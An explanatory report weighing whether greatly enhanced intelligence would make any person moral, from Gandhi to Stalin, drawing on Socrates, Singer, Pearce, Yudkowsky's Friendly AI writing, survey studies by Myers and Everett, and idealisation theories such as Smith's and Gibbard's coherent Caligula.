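# Would greatly enhanced intelligence make anyone good, whether the person began as Gandhi or as Stalin?

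## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's ability to solve problems by thinking, whether through drugs, genes, brain implants or other methods. Some writers on very large enhancements expect them to improve character too. The strongest form of this view is the convergence claim, that any human who becomes intelligent enough will end up wise and moral, whatever their starting values. If so, it hardly matters who receives the enhancement. Otherwise the choice could matter a great deal, because enhancement would help bad people do more harm as well as helping good people do more good.

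The question matters in practice because some writers on artificial intelligence want enhanced humans to work on making it safe. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would probably lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a disaster on that scale.

The convergence claim is that greatly enhanced intelligence would make anyone good, whether the person began as Gandhi or as Stalin. Mohandas Gandhi led India's campaign for independence by nonviolent means and went to prison for it repeatedly. Joseph Stalin ruled the Soviet Union until his death in 1953, and his rule killed millions of people through executions, labour camps and famine. The two men serve as opposite moral extremes because they differed far more in what they wanted, and in what they would do to get it, than in ability. Stalin worked long hours, had a sharp eye for detail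 and outmanoeuvred clever rivals. The intelligence he had did not make him good, so the claim has to be that much greater intelligence would.

The wording has no established author. It resembles early writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about minds smarter than today's humans since the 1990s. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) does use Gandhi as an example, but to explain why an AI able to rewrite its own goals need not rewrite them into bad ones. Gandhi was free to choose evil and did not, because evil was undesirable under the philosophy he already had. That is a reason to expect good values to last, but not to expect bad values to go away, since a Stalin could reason the same way about his own.

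### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems by thinking, whatever the problems are and whoever the solutions hurt. Yudkowsky made the same distinction in *Re: Singularity-worship*, a 1996 message, where he described smartness as the ability to solve some problem and ethics as the question of which problem people should be solving. Some advocates of enhancement use the word more broadly, to include good judgement, empathy and wisdom. That usage makes the convergence claim partly true by definition, since nobody could gain much intelligence without gaining some of the qualities in dispute. The narrow meaning leaves open whether greater intelligence would make people good. It also fits what developers of enhancement would probably do, because they can only aim at a trait they can measure, and IQ is much easier to measure than judgement or empathy.

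An IQ score describes a person's rank in the population more than an amount of intelligence. Test-makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Writers on the subject use "strong enhancement" to mean a gain of 30 to 50 points or more. A gain of 50 points, or about 3.3 standard deviations, would take someone from the average to 150, a score that about one person in 2,300 reaches.

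Adding the same 50 points to a score of 150 gives 200, which is 6.7 standard deviations above the average. If scores followed the bell curve that far out, about one person in 76 billion would reach 200, and 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive. No test can rank a person against people who do not exist, so "an IQ of 200" only means "far beyond anyone on record". Psychologists can study how people with an IQ of 150 behave, but there is nobody to study at the levels that matter most to the convergence claim, so every conclusion about those levels is an extrapolation.

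Wisdom means good judgement about what is worth pursuing and an accurate sense of how far to trust one's own judgement. Psychologists measure some habits of wise reasoning, such as admitting the limits of one's knowledge and taking other people's perspectives, but none of their tests is nearly as well established as IQ tests. Critics of enhancement on internet forums often draw an analogy with role-playing games, in which a wizard can have a very high intelligence score and a middling wisdom score. Whether intelligence and wisdom can differ this much in real people is an empirical question.

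Morality is harder to define without begging the question. This report uses a rough standard that most ethical traditions share: a moral person gives real weight to the interests of others and does not treat them cruelly or betray them, even when this requires sacrifice. The standard is enough to distinguish Gandhi from Stalin, though it does not settle whether eating meat is wrong or how much the rich owe the poor. Using it does not require accepting or rejecting moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Realists can hope that enhanced people will discover moral facts, and those who reject realism can still hope that human beings have enough in common to come to share decent values.

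A person's idealised values are the values they would hold after full information, clear reasoning and long reflection. The best-known version in writing about AI is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should aim at. According to the Arbital entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI would do roughly what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and weigh all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The proposal applies only to the extent that most people would want the same things under those conditions. CEV is therefore a plan for acting on whatever convergence there turns out to be, and does not assert that human values converge.

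### Four strengths of the claim

People who say that intelligence leads to goodness can mean quite different things, depending on whose intelligence they have in mind.

The broadest version of the claim covers every possible mind, human or not. *The Superwisdom Thesis* takes this position about AI, arguing that a system which truly improves itself "cannot maintain arbitrary, destructive goals", because the capacity for self-improvement includes the capacity to recognise that such goals make no sense. *Solace*, an essay on a commentator's own website, makes a looser claim. It starts from studies of exceptionally gifted children, concludes that goodness rises with intelligence, and extends this to language models. But such a tendency allows for many exceptions, and the person who gets the enhancement might be one of them.

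Philosophers have also debated the sweeping version of the claim. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon point out that even humans can ask whether their goals are reasonable and morally defensible, which suggests that a superintelligence could do so too and would settle on reasonable goals. Leonard Dung disagrees in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* He argues that a superintelligent system might know which goals are moral and be able to reconsider its own, but still have no reason to change them, given what it already wants. He is defending the orthogonality thesis, the view that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (a goal an agent has for its own sake).

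A narrower version of the claim covers only human beings, but all of them. On this version, an alien or a machine might stay wicked at any level of intelligence, but enhanced humans would become good because of what they share, such as a common brain design and social instincts. Since it permits no exceptions, Stalin is a fair test. *3 uploading*, an essay about the moral status of human minds copied into computers, warns against assuming that humans are automatically aligned with human values, and names Stalin as the counterexample. He is a good counterexample to the view that being human is enough, but not quite to the convergence claim, which is about what would have happened if he had been enhanced.

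Another version of the claim covers almost every human. The closest current statement of it is *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay that was online by April 2026. The essay disclaims moral realism and denies that all minds converge. It argues that most animals and most AI systems, given the chance to grow smarter and wiser, would end up with values far from ours, and that even humans might diverge radically from one another. But it estimates that the great majority of humans, including people whom others rightly call bad, would choose a world full of flourishing beings. In the discussion that followed, its author put the confidence that this holds for Putin at above 90%, while placing him at around the 90th percentile for evil.

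The convergence claim is stronger than the conclusion of that essay, which mainly compares a future shaped by a bad human with one that is empty or shaped by a non-human mind. Doing better than an empty universe is much easier than being wise and moral, so someone could fully accept the essay's conclusion and still expect an enhanced dictator to be vain, domineering and unjust to many people.

The weakest version covers only humans who start out decent. In a forum debate about AI, one commenter imagined putting a person whose values you generally admire in charge of the world. The person would be given much greater intelligence and knowledge, cured of any mental defects that would lead to blunders, and kept from turning selfish with power, as real people too often do. The commenter thought the result would be much better than the disasters people fear from AI with the wrong goals, and it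 is hard to disagree. But the thought experiment assumes both good values at the start and protection against corruption, so the added intelligence is needed only to carry out those values.

The same commenter added that almost any suitably equipped human in charge would probably be better than an AI that filled the universe with paperclips. This claim again combines a looser requirement on the starting person with a lower standard for the result. Another participant in these debates ranks the likely results by who does the growing, from best to worst: a very careful humanity as a whole, the best single human, a random philosophy professor, and a random human. On this view, each step down is a real loss. An enthusiast about enhancement can consistently hold this position, which contradicts the idea that the starting person hardly matters.

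Yudkowsky's position in 2001 is also closer to this end. He wrote that people who understand how evolution has biased their thinking can largely defeat their own rationalisations, provided they start out believing that altruism is good and rationalisation is bad. He also allowed that a human mind copied into a computer and improved to superintelligence might go wrong through "inherent turpitude".

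The rest of this report covers only the versions about every human and almost every human. The version about every possible mind would settle the question if it were true, but if it is false, the human versions could still be true, because humans might share something that other minds lack. Anyone who defends only the version about people who start out decent has conceded the main point, that one has to choose the right person. Arguing against the two remaining versions takes different evidence. One human who would stay cruel at any level of intelligence is enough to refute the claim about every human, but a critic of the claim about almost every human has to show that such people are common, or that a few of them would be enough to do serious damage.

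### The steps from intelligence to a good result

The convergence claim depends on six steps leading from a cleverer person to a better world, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. Enhancement corrects the person's beliefs. It might instead make the person better at defending the beliefs he or she already has.
2. Corrected beliefs change the person's values. A better theory of farming would stop a ruler who starves a province by mistake. A ruler who wants the province empty would find other uses for it.
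3. The changed values agree with those of other enhanced people. Two people can both revise their values with great care and move further apart.
4. What they agree on is good. Enhanced people might, for instance, all come to think that the unenhanced count for very little.
5. The person acts on it. Motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right brings with it some motive to do it, promises only *some* motive, and fear or ambition may be stronger.
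6. The result for everyone else is good. People with excellent intentions can still make enormous mistakes, or get into conflicts with each other that none of them wanted.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9⁶, or about 53%. So someone can find each step likely and still think the whole argument is only slightly more likely than not to hold.

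The step about agreement deserves some suspicion, because people often substitute it for the next step. Shared instincts or a shared interest could lead enhanced people to the same view even if it were wrong. Full agreement is also unnecessary. Enhanced people could differ for ever about religion, art and the best form of government and all be decent to their neighbours, which would be good enough for deciding whom to enhance.

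Arguments from idealised values tend to begin partway down this list, with what a person would want after getting full information and reflecting for a long time. In the essay on Putin, for example, he has everything he wants, is under no pressure to hold on to power, can learn any fact and can choose to make himself wiser as well as smarter. A Putin who gained only intelligence would still have rivals, a past to justify and a strong incentive not to look closely at either. One reader of the essay objected on these grounds, doubting that a Putin with all the power would ever reflect, since people dislike changing their minds and may not listen to advisers who imply that they are bad.

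## Why might greater intelligence make anyone good?

Defenders of the convergence claim must explain why greater intelligence would change even someone with good reasons not to examine his own values. Philosophers and futurists have offered at least five explanations. Greater intelligence might give a person knowledge of his real interests, accurate beliefs about the facts, consistency, an understanding of other minds, or access to a morality already present in all humans.

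### Nobody does wrong knowingly

The oldest explanation comes from Socrates, the Athenian philosopher who died in 399 BC. Plato, in *The Socratic Paradox* (the title under which a modern ethics reader prints the second half of his dialogue *Protagoras*), has Socrates argue that wrongdoing comes from ignorance. Filled out with what Socrates believed about the soul, the argument runs like this:

1. Everyone wants what is best for himself or herself.
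2. People always choose whichever available option they believe is best.
3. Doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer.
4. So anyone who does wrong has made a mistake about what is best, and would stop on learning the truth.

The claim that people always choose what they believe is best sounds false, since most people can remember doing something they knew was a bad idea. Socrates defends it by assuming that pleasure and goodness are the same thing. Boise State University's *The Protagoras*, an outline of the dialogue's arguments, defines a thing as bad, on this assumption, if and only if it produces more pain than pleasure overall. A man might say that he did something he knew was bad because pleasure overcame him. If pleasure is the good, he is saying that he chose the worse option because the good overcame him, which is absurd. Socrates concludes that the man must have mistaken a smaller good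 for a larger one. Nearby pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do, and someone skilled at measuring pleasures would not make this mistake.

This version suits cognitive enhancement well. Comparing consequences across time is a problem to solve, and a cleverer person should solve it better.

The obvious objection is that people act against their own judgement. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a smoker who thinks it best to skip the cigarette with his morning coffee, but smokes it while still thinking so. A follower of Socrates can reply that the smoker has only a belief, which temptation can overcome, and that real knowledge would have stopped him from smoking. But if knowledge counts as knowledge only when it governs action, a very intelligent person could master every argument against cruelty and still not "know" that cruelty is wrong.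 On a common reading, Plato later gave up the view that knowledge guarantees right action. In the *Republic* he divides the soul into parts, so that appetite can oppose reason.

Stalin, though, wanted power, and his crimes helped him keep it until he died in office. They were not lapses of will like the smoker's. The argument applies to him only if doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer even when it gets him everything he wants. Socrates accepted this premise because he thought the long-term effect on the soul mattered more than pleasure or success. That may persuade someone who already cares about his soul, but skill at weighing pleasures and pains gives nobody else a reason to start caring.

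Some modern philosophers make the argument without appealing to self-interest. Myers and Everett (2026) summarise their reasoning in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* If moral claims state discoverable facts, a more intelligent person should discover more of them, and if moral reasons motivate any rational agent, discovering them is enough to motivate that person. Myers and Everett also give the standard counterexample, which is that people with psychopathy can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well without feeling moved to follow them. A defender of the argument can reply that psychopaths know only what other people *call* wrong. That may be true, but the main evidence of a psychopath's ignorance is that he is unmoved, which is the same difficulty as with the smoker.

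### Mistakes about the facts

A more modest argument is that a lot of wrongdoing rests on false factual beliefs. Many judges who condemned witches believed that the accused had killed children and cattle by magic. If they had learned what causes disease, they could have let the accused go home without caring any less about children and cattle.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with an imaginary planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. The Dexters favour the right and the Sinisters the left, and both treat the matter as a moral one. Underneath, both want fewer traffic accidents, so accident statistics would settle the dispute. He also describes the repair in general terms. Suppose a person starts from an underlying value B, adds a factual error C, and arrives at the moral conclusion A. Replacing the error with the true fact D leads from the same value to a better conclusion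 E:

- before correction: B + C → A
- after correction: B + D → E

Value B stays the same throughout, which is an advantage because the argument then requires neither moral realism nor any claim that knowledge motivates. The argument is almost certainly right about many cases.

The argument goes no further because it depends on B being decent. Yudkowsky gave both factions the same humane aim, so the facts could settle their quarrel. If the Dexters had wanted to humiliate the Sinisters, accident statistics could not have dissuaded them.

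A defender can reply that people with ugly aims nearly always offer factual reasons for them, as though they too felt that cruelty needs an excuse. Another of Yudkowsky's examples gives a reason for caution. Someone proposes that the wishes of "Pfolk", people whose surnames begin with P, should count for half as much as anyone else's. Asked why, she says that equality would make her unhappy. When that fails, she says Pfolk give 90% of all mime performances and deserve what they get. If someone disproved the figure, she would probably look for a third reason, since her prejudice came before any of them. Whether greater intelligence would reduce this kind of self-deception or make it worse is an empirical question.

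Some false beliefs also stop people from behaving badly. A man who avoids fraud only because he overestimates his chance of getting caught will behave worse once he learns the true odds.

### Consistency

Peter Singer, an Australian moral philosopher, argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning is like stepping onto an escalator. Someone who starts reasoning for a limited purpose may be taken further than they meant to go.

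People live in groups and have to defend their conduct to one another. Saying "This is good for me" persuades nobody else, so they appeal to reasons that any member of the group could accept, and such reasons give the speaker's interests no special weight. A thoughtful person then notices that the same reasons apply to people outside the group. Limiting moral concern to one's tribe or nation starts to seem arbitrary, and eventually so does limiting it to one's species. This reasoning ends at equal consideration for the interests of everyone who has any, including animals.

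Yudkowsky gives a psychological account of how the process begins. If John Doe announces that his philosophy is "look out for John Doe", Sally Smith will take it as advice to look out for Sally Smith. To win her support, he has to appeal to her interests or argue in terms that do not depend on who is speaking. Yudkowsky thinks all humans feel pressure towards what he calls moral symmetry, the expectation that treating people differently requires a relevant difference between them. He attributes this pressure to the way people think about causes and to a long evolutionary history of persuading others and resisting their persuasion.

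Greater intelligence should help people notice when they contradict themselves, since finding contradictions is a problem-solving skill. But the argument that this would make them good also depends on their offering impartial reasons in the first place. An egoist who says "I want this and I am going to take it" has made no claim that applies to anyone else, so there is nothing for him to contradict.

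Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to refute egoism with what he called the principle of generic consistency. He reasoned that every agent has to regard his own freedom and well-being as necessary, because he could not act without them. The agent must therefore claim a right to them simply because he is an agent. Since other people are agents too, he contradicts himself if he denies them the same right. Myers and Everett mention the principle because at least one writer has used it to argue that AI systems would converge on a moral code.

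Critics reject the step from needing something to having a right to it. Stalin could have said that he needed his freedom and would kill to keep it, without thinking he had a right to it. Singer himself concedes in *Practical Ethics* that no answer to the question "why act morally?" will give everybody an overwhelming reason to act morally.

The best reply is that people are not consistent egoists. Nearly everyone grows up making excuses to parents and friends, complains of unfairness when they lose out, and dislikes being caught in a double standard. Stalin justified his rule in the name of the workers, and a more intelligent Stalin might have found it harder to overlook how they were doing. That gives the argument some influence on him, but only a little, because a dictator who can imprison his critics rarely has to persuade them.

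People can also become more consistent without becoming kinder. Someone who realises that he treats foreigners worse than neighbours can remove the inconsistency by caring more about foreigners or less about his neighbours. The psychologist Steven Pinker has used Singer's escalator to help explain a long historical decline in violence, but a trend across whole societies could have many other causes.

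### Feeling what others feel

David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, thinks that cruelty is itself a failure of intelligence. The argument of Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, can be set out in four premises:

1. The suffering of other beings is a real feature of the world.
2. Greater intelligence means representing the world more fully and accurately.
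3. Nobody can represent suffering accurately without feeling something of what it is like.
4. Nobody who felt another being's pain as their own would wantonly cause it.

Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which a person who sees someone else get hurt feels pain too. He imagines a "full-spectrum superintelligence", a mind with a much more general form of this ability. It would understand your feelings and point of view better than you do.

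Pearce himself raises the objection that some sociopaths score highly on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer, but do not care. He replies that they know less than they appear to. A sociopath knows that the victim is in pain but fails to grasp the pain itself, and Pearce counts this as an intellectual failure, like any other inability to perceive part of the world. He thinks ordinary people have a version of the same defect, and that by the standards of wiser successors "perhaps we're all quasi-sociopaths". In his view, the feeling that the world centres on oneself is a delusion that evolution favoured because it helped our ancestors to reproduce.

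A torturer is a harder case, because he uses his understanding of pain. He needs to know which threats frighten this prisoner, what hurts most, and how close the prisoner is to giving in, so a better grasp of the prisoner's mind would make him better at his work. Pearce could fairly reply that the torturer predicts the pain without sharing it, but this reply shows how much the argument relies on the third premise, that accurate representation requires shared feeling. Predicting what people feel and sharing what they feel are different abilities, and problem-solving intelligence plainly improves only prediction. Pearce says much the same about human evolution when he describes our talent for reading minds as "Machiavellian intelligence", a self-centred parody of the kind he hopes for.

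Shared pain would not guarantee kindness either. A person who can't bear to watch suffering can relieve it, but can also look away or leave the work to others. Stalin signed lists of people to be shot and did not have to watch the shootings. Pearce's ideal mind could not look away, since it would fully represent everyone's experience, but nobody knows how to make such a mind.

Another problem with using Pearce's argument to support the convergence claim is that his conclusion is about a being with all six components of full-spectrum superintelligence. IQ tests measure only one of them. Someone who gained 50 IQ points might be no better at the two that matter most here, which are taking other people's perspectives and telling what is important from what is trivial.

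Pearce's recommendation therefore amounts to cognitive enhancement combined with moral enhancement, meaning an intervention to improve people's motives or character. He discusses candidates such as safer drugs modelled on MDMA (ecstasy) and ways to boost oxytocin, a hormone involved in trust and bonding. He warns that oxytocin can make people less friendly to outsiders as it bonds them to their own group. He also doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want humans to continue in their present form, given how they treat other animals. So even if his argument works, the resulting goodness might not be the kind most people hope for.

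### What all humans share

The remaining argument relies on what humans have in common. Yudkowsky developed it in 2001 while trying to work out how programmers could give an AI a morality that was more than a copy of their own opinions.

Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI moral judgements along with their causes, which he called "shapers". Some shapers are familiar principles, such as the equal worth of persons, and others lie deeper, such as the pressure towards moral symmetry. An "anchor" is a judgement whose reasons the programmer cannot fully state. The AI would treat it as a clue and trace it back to its sources. Once it understood the sources, the AI could discard any conclusion that rested on a factual error or a rationalisation. Yudkowsky expected that if two people with different moral views each taught such an AI, the AIs' moral views would end up closer together than their teachers'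 were.

He based this on a picture of the mind in three layers:

- The bottom layer is the basic mental design that nearly all humans share. Yudkowsky puts the figure at 99% or more of people for almost any complex adaptation.
- The middle layer consists of traits that vary along a bell curve, such as the strength of an emotion.
- The top layer is personal, and holds an individual's memories, beliefs and acquired ideas.

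The AI's morality was to rest on the lower two layers and use nothing from the programmer's personal layer. In the document's FAQ, Yudkowsky answers "Who are you to decide?" with "Absolutely nobody!" He would ground morality in the mental processes that people everywhere use to build their philosophies. He accepts that there may be no single correct definition of friendliness, but says it is enough of a target that 95% of people would agree that an AI should not wipe out the human species.

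On this argument, Gandhi and Stalin shared the bottom layer and differed mainly in the personal one, so enough intelligent reflection would correct the errors in the personal layer and bring the two men closer together. Yudkowsky also gives a reason to think well of the layer they shared. Evolution could give people generous moral principles with little harm to their reproductive success, because it had also given them a tendency to rationalise exceptions in their own favour. He thinks someone who kept the principles but lost the rationalisations would be an altruist almost all the time.

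The problem is how Yudkowsky's proposal deals with selfishness. Each person's selfish wishes favour that person, so they roughly cancel out when the AI combines everyone's wishes. Altruistic wishes agree with each other, so they add up. If one child demands a whole candy bar and another proposes half each, Yudkowsky says the fair answer is half each, not a compromise that gives the greedy child three-quarters. If 95% of humanity agrees about this, it doesn't matter that each of the other 5% wants the whole solar system.

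This may be a good plan for an AI that draws on billions of people, but it does not carry over to a single enhanced human. Stalin's selfish wishes would all favour Stalin, with no one else's to cancel them out, and greater intelligence would help him satisfy them as readily as it helped him follow his principles. The middle layer is also a problem, because a man with an exceptionally strong love of power has the same basic design as everyone else, yet might reflect just as carefully and still choose differently.

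A defender can answer that careful reflection would remove the selfishness, since no impartial principle singles out Stalin. But Yudkowsky expected this only of people who already valued altruism and distrusted rationalisation. Other people who notice that their selfish conduct contradicts their generous principles can drop the principles. The argument makes it likely that enhanced humans would have more in common morally than a random collection of minds. It is less clear whether they would reach the same values, and the argument does not show that each of them would be good.

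### Why the claim sounds plausible

People may also believe the claim without thinking of any of these arguments. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite research showing that laypeople associate intelligence with being careful and socially competent, and not with being dishonest or unreliable. They suggest that this is partly due to the affect heuristic, a tendency to answer questions by consulting one's feelings. People feel warmly about intelligence, so they assume that intelligent people have other good qualities.

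Myers and Everett tested the inference directly in nine studies. They preregistered all nine, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. By their count, the studies had 3,895 participants, most of them British. Four pilot studies asked only about AI. The five main studies compared an AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom.

In one of the main studies, participants read that experts had rated Tom or OmegaAI as extremely high or very low in intelligence. They rated the highly intelligent version as more moral, and the difference in described intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in their ratings. In another, Tom took a pill that raised his intelligence from very low to superhuman. His average morality rating rose by only 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about 1.1 points for an AI after a similar increase in intelligence.

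The last three studies are more revealing, because the researchers told participants to think of intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They also distinguished moral competence (understanding moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action is right or wrong) from moral motivation (wanting to help others, avoid harm and be fair). Someone who became more intelligent in this sense could well become more morally competent, but being better at achieving their goals wouldn't obviously give them a reason to want to help anyone.

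Participants expected both to rise. The table gives the results for moral motivation, trustworthiness and danger in the two studies where Tom or OmegaAI became far more intelligent. One study collected ratings before and after the change, and the other asked directly how much each quality would change. Effects are in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

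| Quality | Tom, before and after | AI, before and after | Tom, asked directly | AI, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | 0.56 | 1.07 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.12 (not significant) | 1.05 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Danger | 0.29 | −0.17 | 0.20 | 0.46 |

Participants thought that a much cleverer Tom would care more about other people, but they trusted him barely more than before and thought him somewhat more dangerous. They seem to have believed a weak form of the convergence claim without being willing to rely on it.

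In a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues, cited by Myers and Everett, however, people associated superhuman intelligence from brain technology with immorality and saw its users as less human. Myers and Everett suggest that participants may have seen human enhancement as impure or unnatural. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Tom's pill was also artificial. People's intuitions about enhanced humans apparently depend a good deal on how researchers describe the enhancement.

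These findings weaken the case for trusting the intuition. Participants were told little more than that a man had become better at getting what he wanted, and they inferred that he wanted to help others. If people infer this so readily, many would find the convergence claim plausible whether or not it was true.

The claim could still be true, because a belief with a poor origin can be correct. People may also have learned the association from experience, if the clever people they know do tend to behave better. And the researchers varied intelligence and morality separately, so they never asked participants what would happen if a cruel man like Stalin became brilliant.

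## Would fully informed people come to share the same values?

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about an ideal person who knows every relevant fact, reasons without error and has unlimited time to think. Idealisation theories explain what is good, or what someone has reason to do, by what such a person would want or approve of. These theories bear on the convergence claim because strong enhancement would move a real person some way towards the ideal. If everyone who reached it would want the same things, enhancement should tend to bring Gandhi's and Stalin's values closer together.

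### From the ideal observer to the fully rational agent

The American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can picture them vividly. The observer has no personal stake in the outcome, feels no special passion for or against anyone, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human being.

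Two such observers would probably agree about a lot, but largely because Firth defined them as impartial, which removes much of what people fight over. To become one, Stalin would have to lose all stake in his own success, and he would then hardly be the same person. Cognitive enhancement might give him the knowledge and perhaps the imagination, but it would not make him impartial, and an intervention that did would be moral enhancement.

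Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, started from people's own desires. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly recalls the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter. A man who has avoided dogs since one bit him in childhood might lose his aversion this way, and Brandt would then count the aversion as irrational.

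This is closer to what enhancement might do, but it gives less reason to expect agreement. Two people with different temperaments could both complete the therapy and still want different things. The therapy could even make someone worse. For example, an honest official who dwells vividly on everything a bribe would buy may become dishonest while remaining greedy.

Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, expected much more agreement. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argued that nobody has any reason to do anything unless fully rational people would converge in what they want, and that we can have some confidence that they would. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, disputes both claims. On his account, Smith's fully rational person meets three conditions:

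- The person has no false beliefs.
- The person has all the relevant true beliefs.
- The person deliberates correctly. This includes using imagination, choosing effective means, being free of depression and apathy, and wanting his or her desires to form a coherent and justified whole.

Smith took most of this from Bernard Williams, a British philosopher who thought that people could meet such conditions and still have different reasons for action. They described nearly the same ideal person but disagreed about whether all such people would want the same things, so the description does not settle the question.

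Smith did not expect everyone to like the same drinks. A beer drinker and a wine drinker can agree that whoever prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. But Sobel uses a distinction drawn by the American philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that this way of reconciling different preferences works only for tastes, not ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach is a taste, because he would happily eat it if he came to like it. He opposes cruelty as an ideal, since he does not want to be cruel even if he came to enjoy it.

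To converge fully, rational people would have to agree about which preferences are mere tastes and hold the same ideals. Someone who regards cruelty as a taste would have to start seeing it as something to avoid however much one enjoys it. Smith's three conditions don't obviously bring this about.

Smith was confident partly because moral argument has helped produce wide agreement on questions that once divided people bitterly, such as slavery. He blamed many remaining disputes on poor conditions for argument, such as deference to religious authority. This history is evidence that people can reason their way to better values. But many slaveholders gave up their slaves because of laws or armies, and it is hard to know how many would have been persuaded by argument alone.

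The British philosopher Derek Parfit also hoped for agreement, though mainly in moral beliefs. In *On What Matters* (2011), he suggested that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He feared that lasting disagreement among careful thinkers might threaten the belief that anything matters at all (Baumann 2018, *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*).

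Parfit tried to show that three rival traditions in moral philosophy already agree more than their followers think. In outline, his argument runs:

1. Kantians should follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal.
2. Everyone has strong reasons to want whatever is best from an impartial point of view, and no other reasons decisively outweigh them.
3. So the principles everyone could rationally will are the ones that would make things go best if everybody accepted them. Those are the principles of rule consequentialism.
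4. Nobody could reasonably reject these principles, so contractualists should accept them too.

Parfit concluded that the three groups "are climbing the same mountain on different sides". Baumann notes that defenders of all three traditions have complained that Parfit misrepresented their view. Even if the argument works, it shows only that people who already want a moral theory could settle on the same principles. A cruel person might accept the second premise as a claim about his reasons and still not want what is impartially best, or he might deny that he has such reasons.

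### Caligula and the coherent eccentrics

Gibbard also supplied the best-known counterexample to convergence, an imaginary figure called the "ideally coherent Caligula." The historical Caligula was a Roman emperor whom ancient writers describe as cruel and erratic. The only thing Gibbard's Caligula wants for its own sake is for other people to suffer as much as possible. He knows all the facts, his plans fit together, and he would still endorse his aim after any amount of thought.

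Sharon Street, an American philosopher, discussed him in 2009 along with other "ideally coherent eccentrics". One, borrowed from John Rawls, wants above all to count blades of grass. Another comes from David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger. A third is Parfit's man with future-Tuesday indifference, who cares about his own pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday.

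Street accepts that if these characters are coherent, they are making no mistake. On her view, a person's reasons depend on their own values, so Caligula has good reason to torture people, and everyone else has good reason to stop him. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, argues that Street still needs to explain what claims about reasons mean. The answer affects whether Caligula and his opponents are contradicting each other.

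Defenders of convergence hold that full information and coherence make everyone moral, so they must deny that Caligula is a fully informed, coherent human being. They have to say what is wrong with him, and there are four main candidates.

Caligula knows what his victims feel, at least well enough to predict it. If a defender of convergence replies that he is still missing a fact, namely that suffering is bad, the defender has assumed that there are moral facts and that nobody could know this one and remain cruel. Those assumptions are most of what the example was meant to test. Sobel warns more generally that anyone can guarantee convergence by refusing to say that people have deliberated properly until they reach the approved conclusion.

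**He contradicts himself.** This objection works quite well against a man with future-Tuesday indifference, who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, sees some rational pressure to avoid arbitrary distinctions, and pain feels no different on a Tuesday. The man may also be in conflict with himself over time. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes a version of him whose preferences change at midnight, so his earlier selves scheme to make his Tuesday self suffer.

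But he could also remove the inconsistency by ceasing to care about any future agony, which in Chappell's words might just make him "more consistently irrational". Caligula has even less inconsistency to remove. If someone accuses him of arbitrarily exempting himself from the suffering he wants for others, he can start wanting his own suffering too, which would make him perfectly impartial without making him any kinder.

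**He fails to respond to reasons that he has.** This was Parfit's own answer. Parfit thought everyone has a reason to want to avoid all future agony, whatever they desire, so people can be badly irrational without contradicting themselves. That may be right about Caligula, but it does not mean he would change. Chappell explains that normative truths, or truths about what people ought to do, have no causal power on Parfit's view, so they cannot make Caligula want what he ought to want.

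One answer is that no human being could be like a truly coherent Caligula. Street herself stresses how strange he would be. The real emperor had a family, fears, pleasures and a wish for admiration, and a human with only one ultimate desire would barely be recognisable as a person. This answer does not beg the question, because it rests on a claim about human psychology that could turn out to be false.

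Calling an imaginary Caligula "coherent" does not prove that such a person is possible or show how common he would be. The example is a problem mainly for anyone who thinks that reason alone guarantees goodness. Someone who makes the claim only about humans can concede that Caligula would stay cruel and still insist that every real person has enough other concerns to outweigh cruelty.

A critic could then answer with someone much less strange, such as a man who loves his children, enjoys music and thinks his enemies deserve whatever he does to them. His plenty of ordinary human concerns would have to outweigh his attitude toward his enemies in the end, and full information does not obviously ensure that.

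### One person, several idealised selves

To ask whether Gandhi's idealised values match Stalin's is to assume that each man has a single set of idealised values. Sobel and Connie Rosati, another American philosopher, questioned this assumption in the 1990s, when writing about theories that define a person's good as what that person would want if fully informed about the lives open to them.

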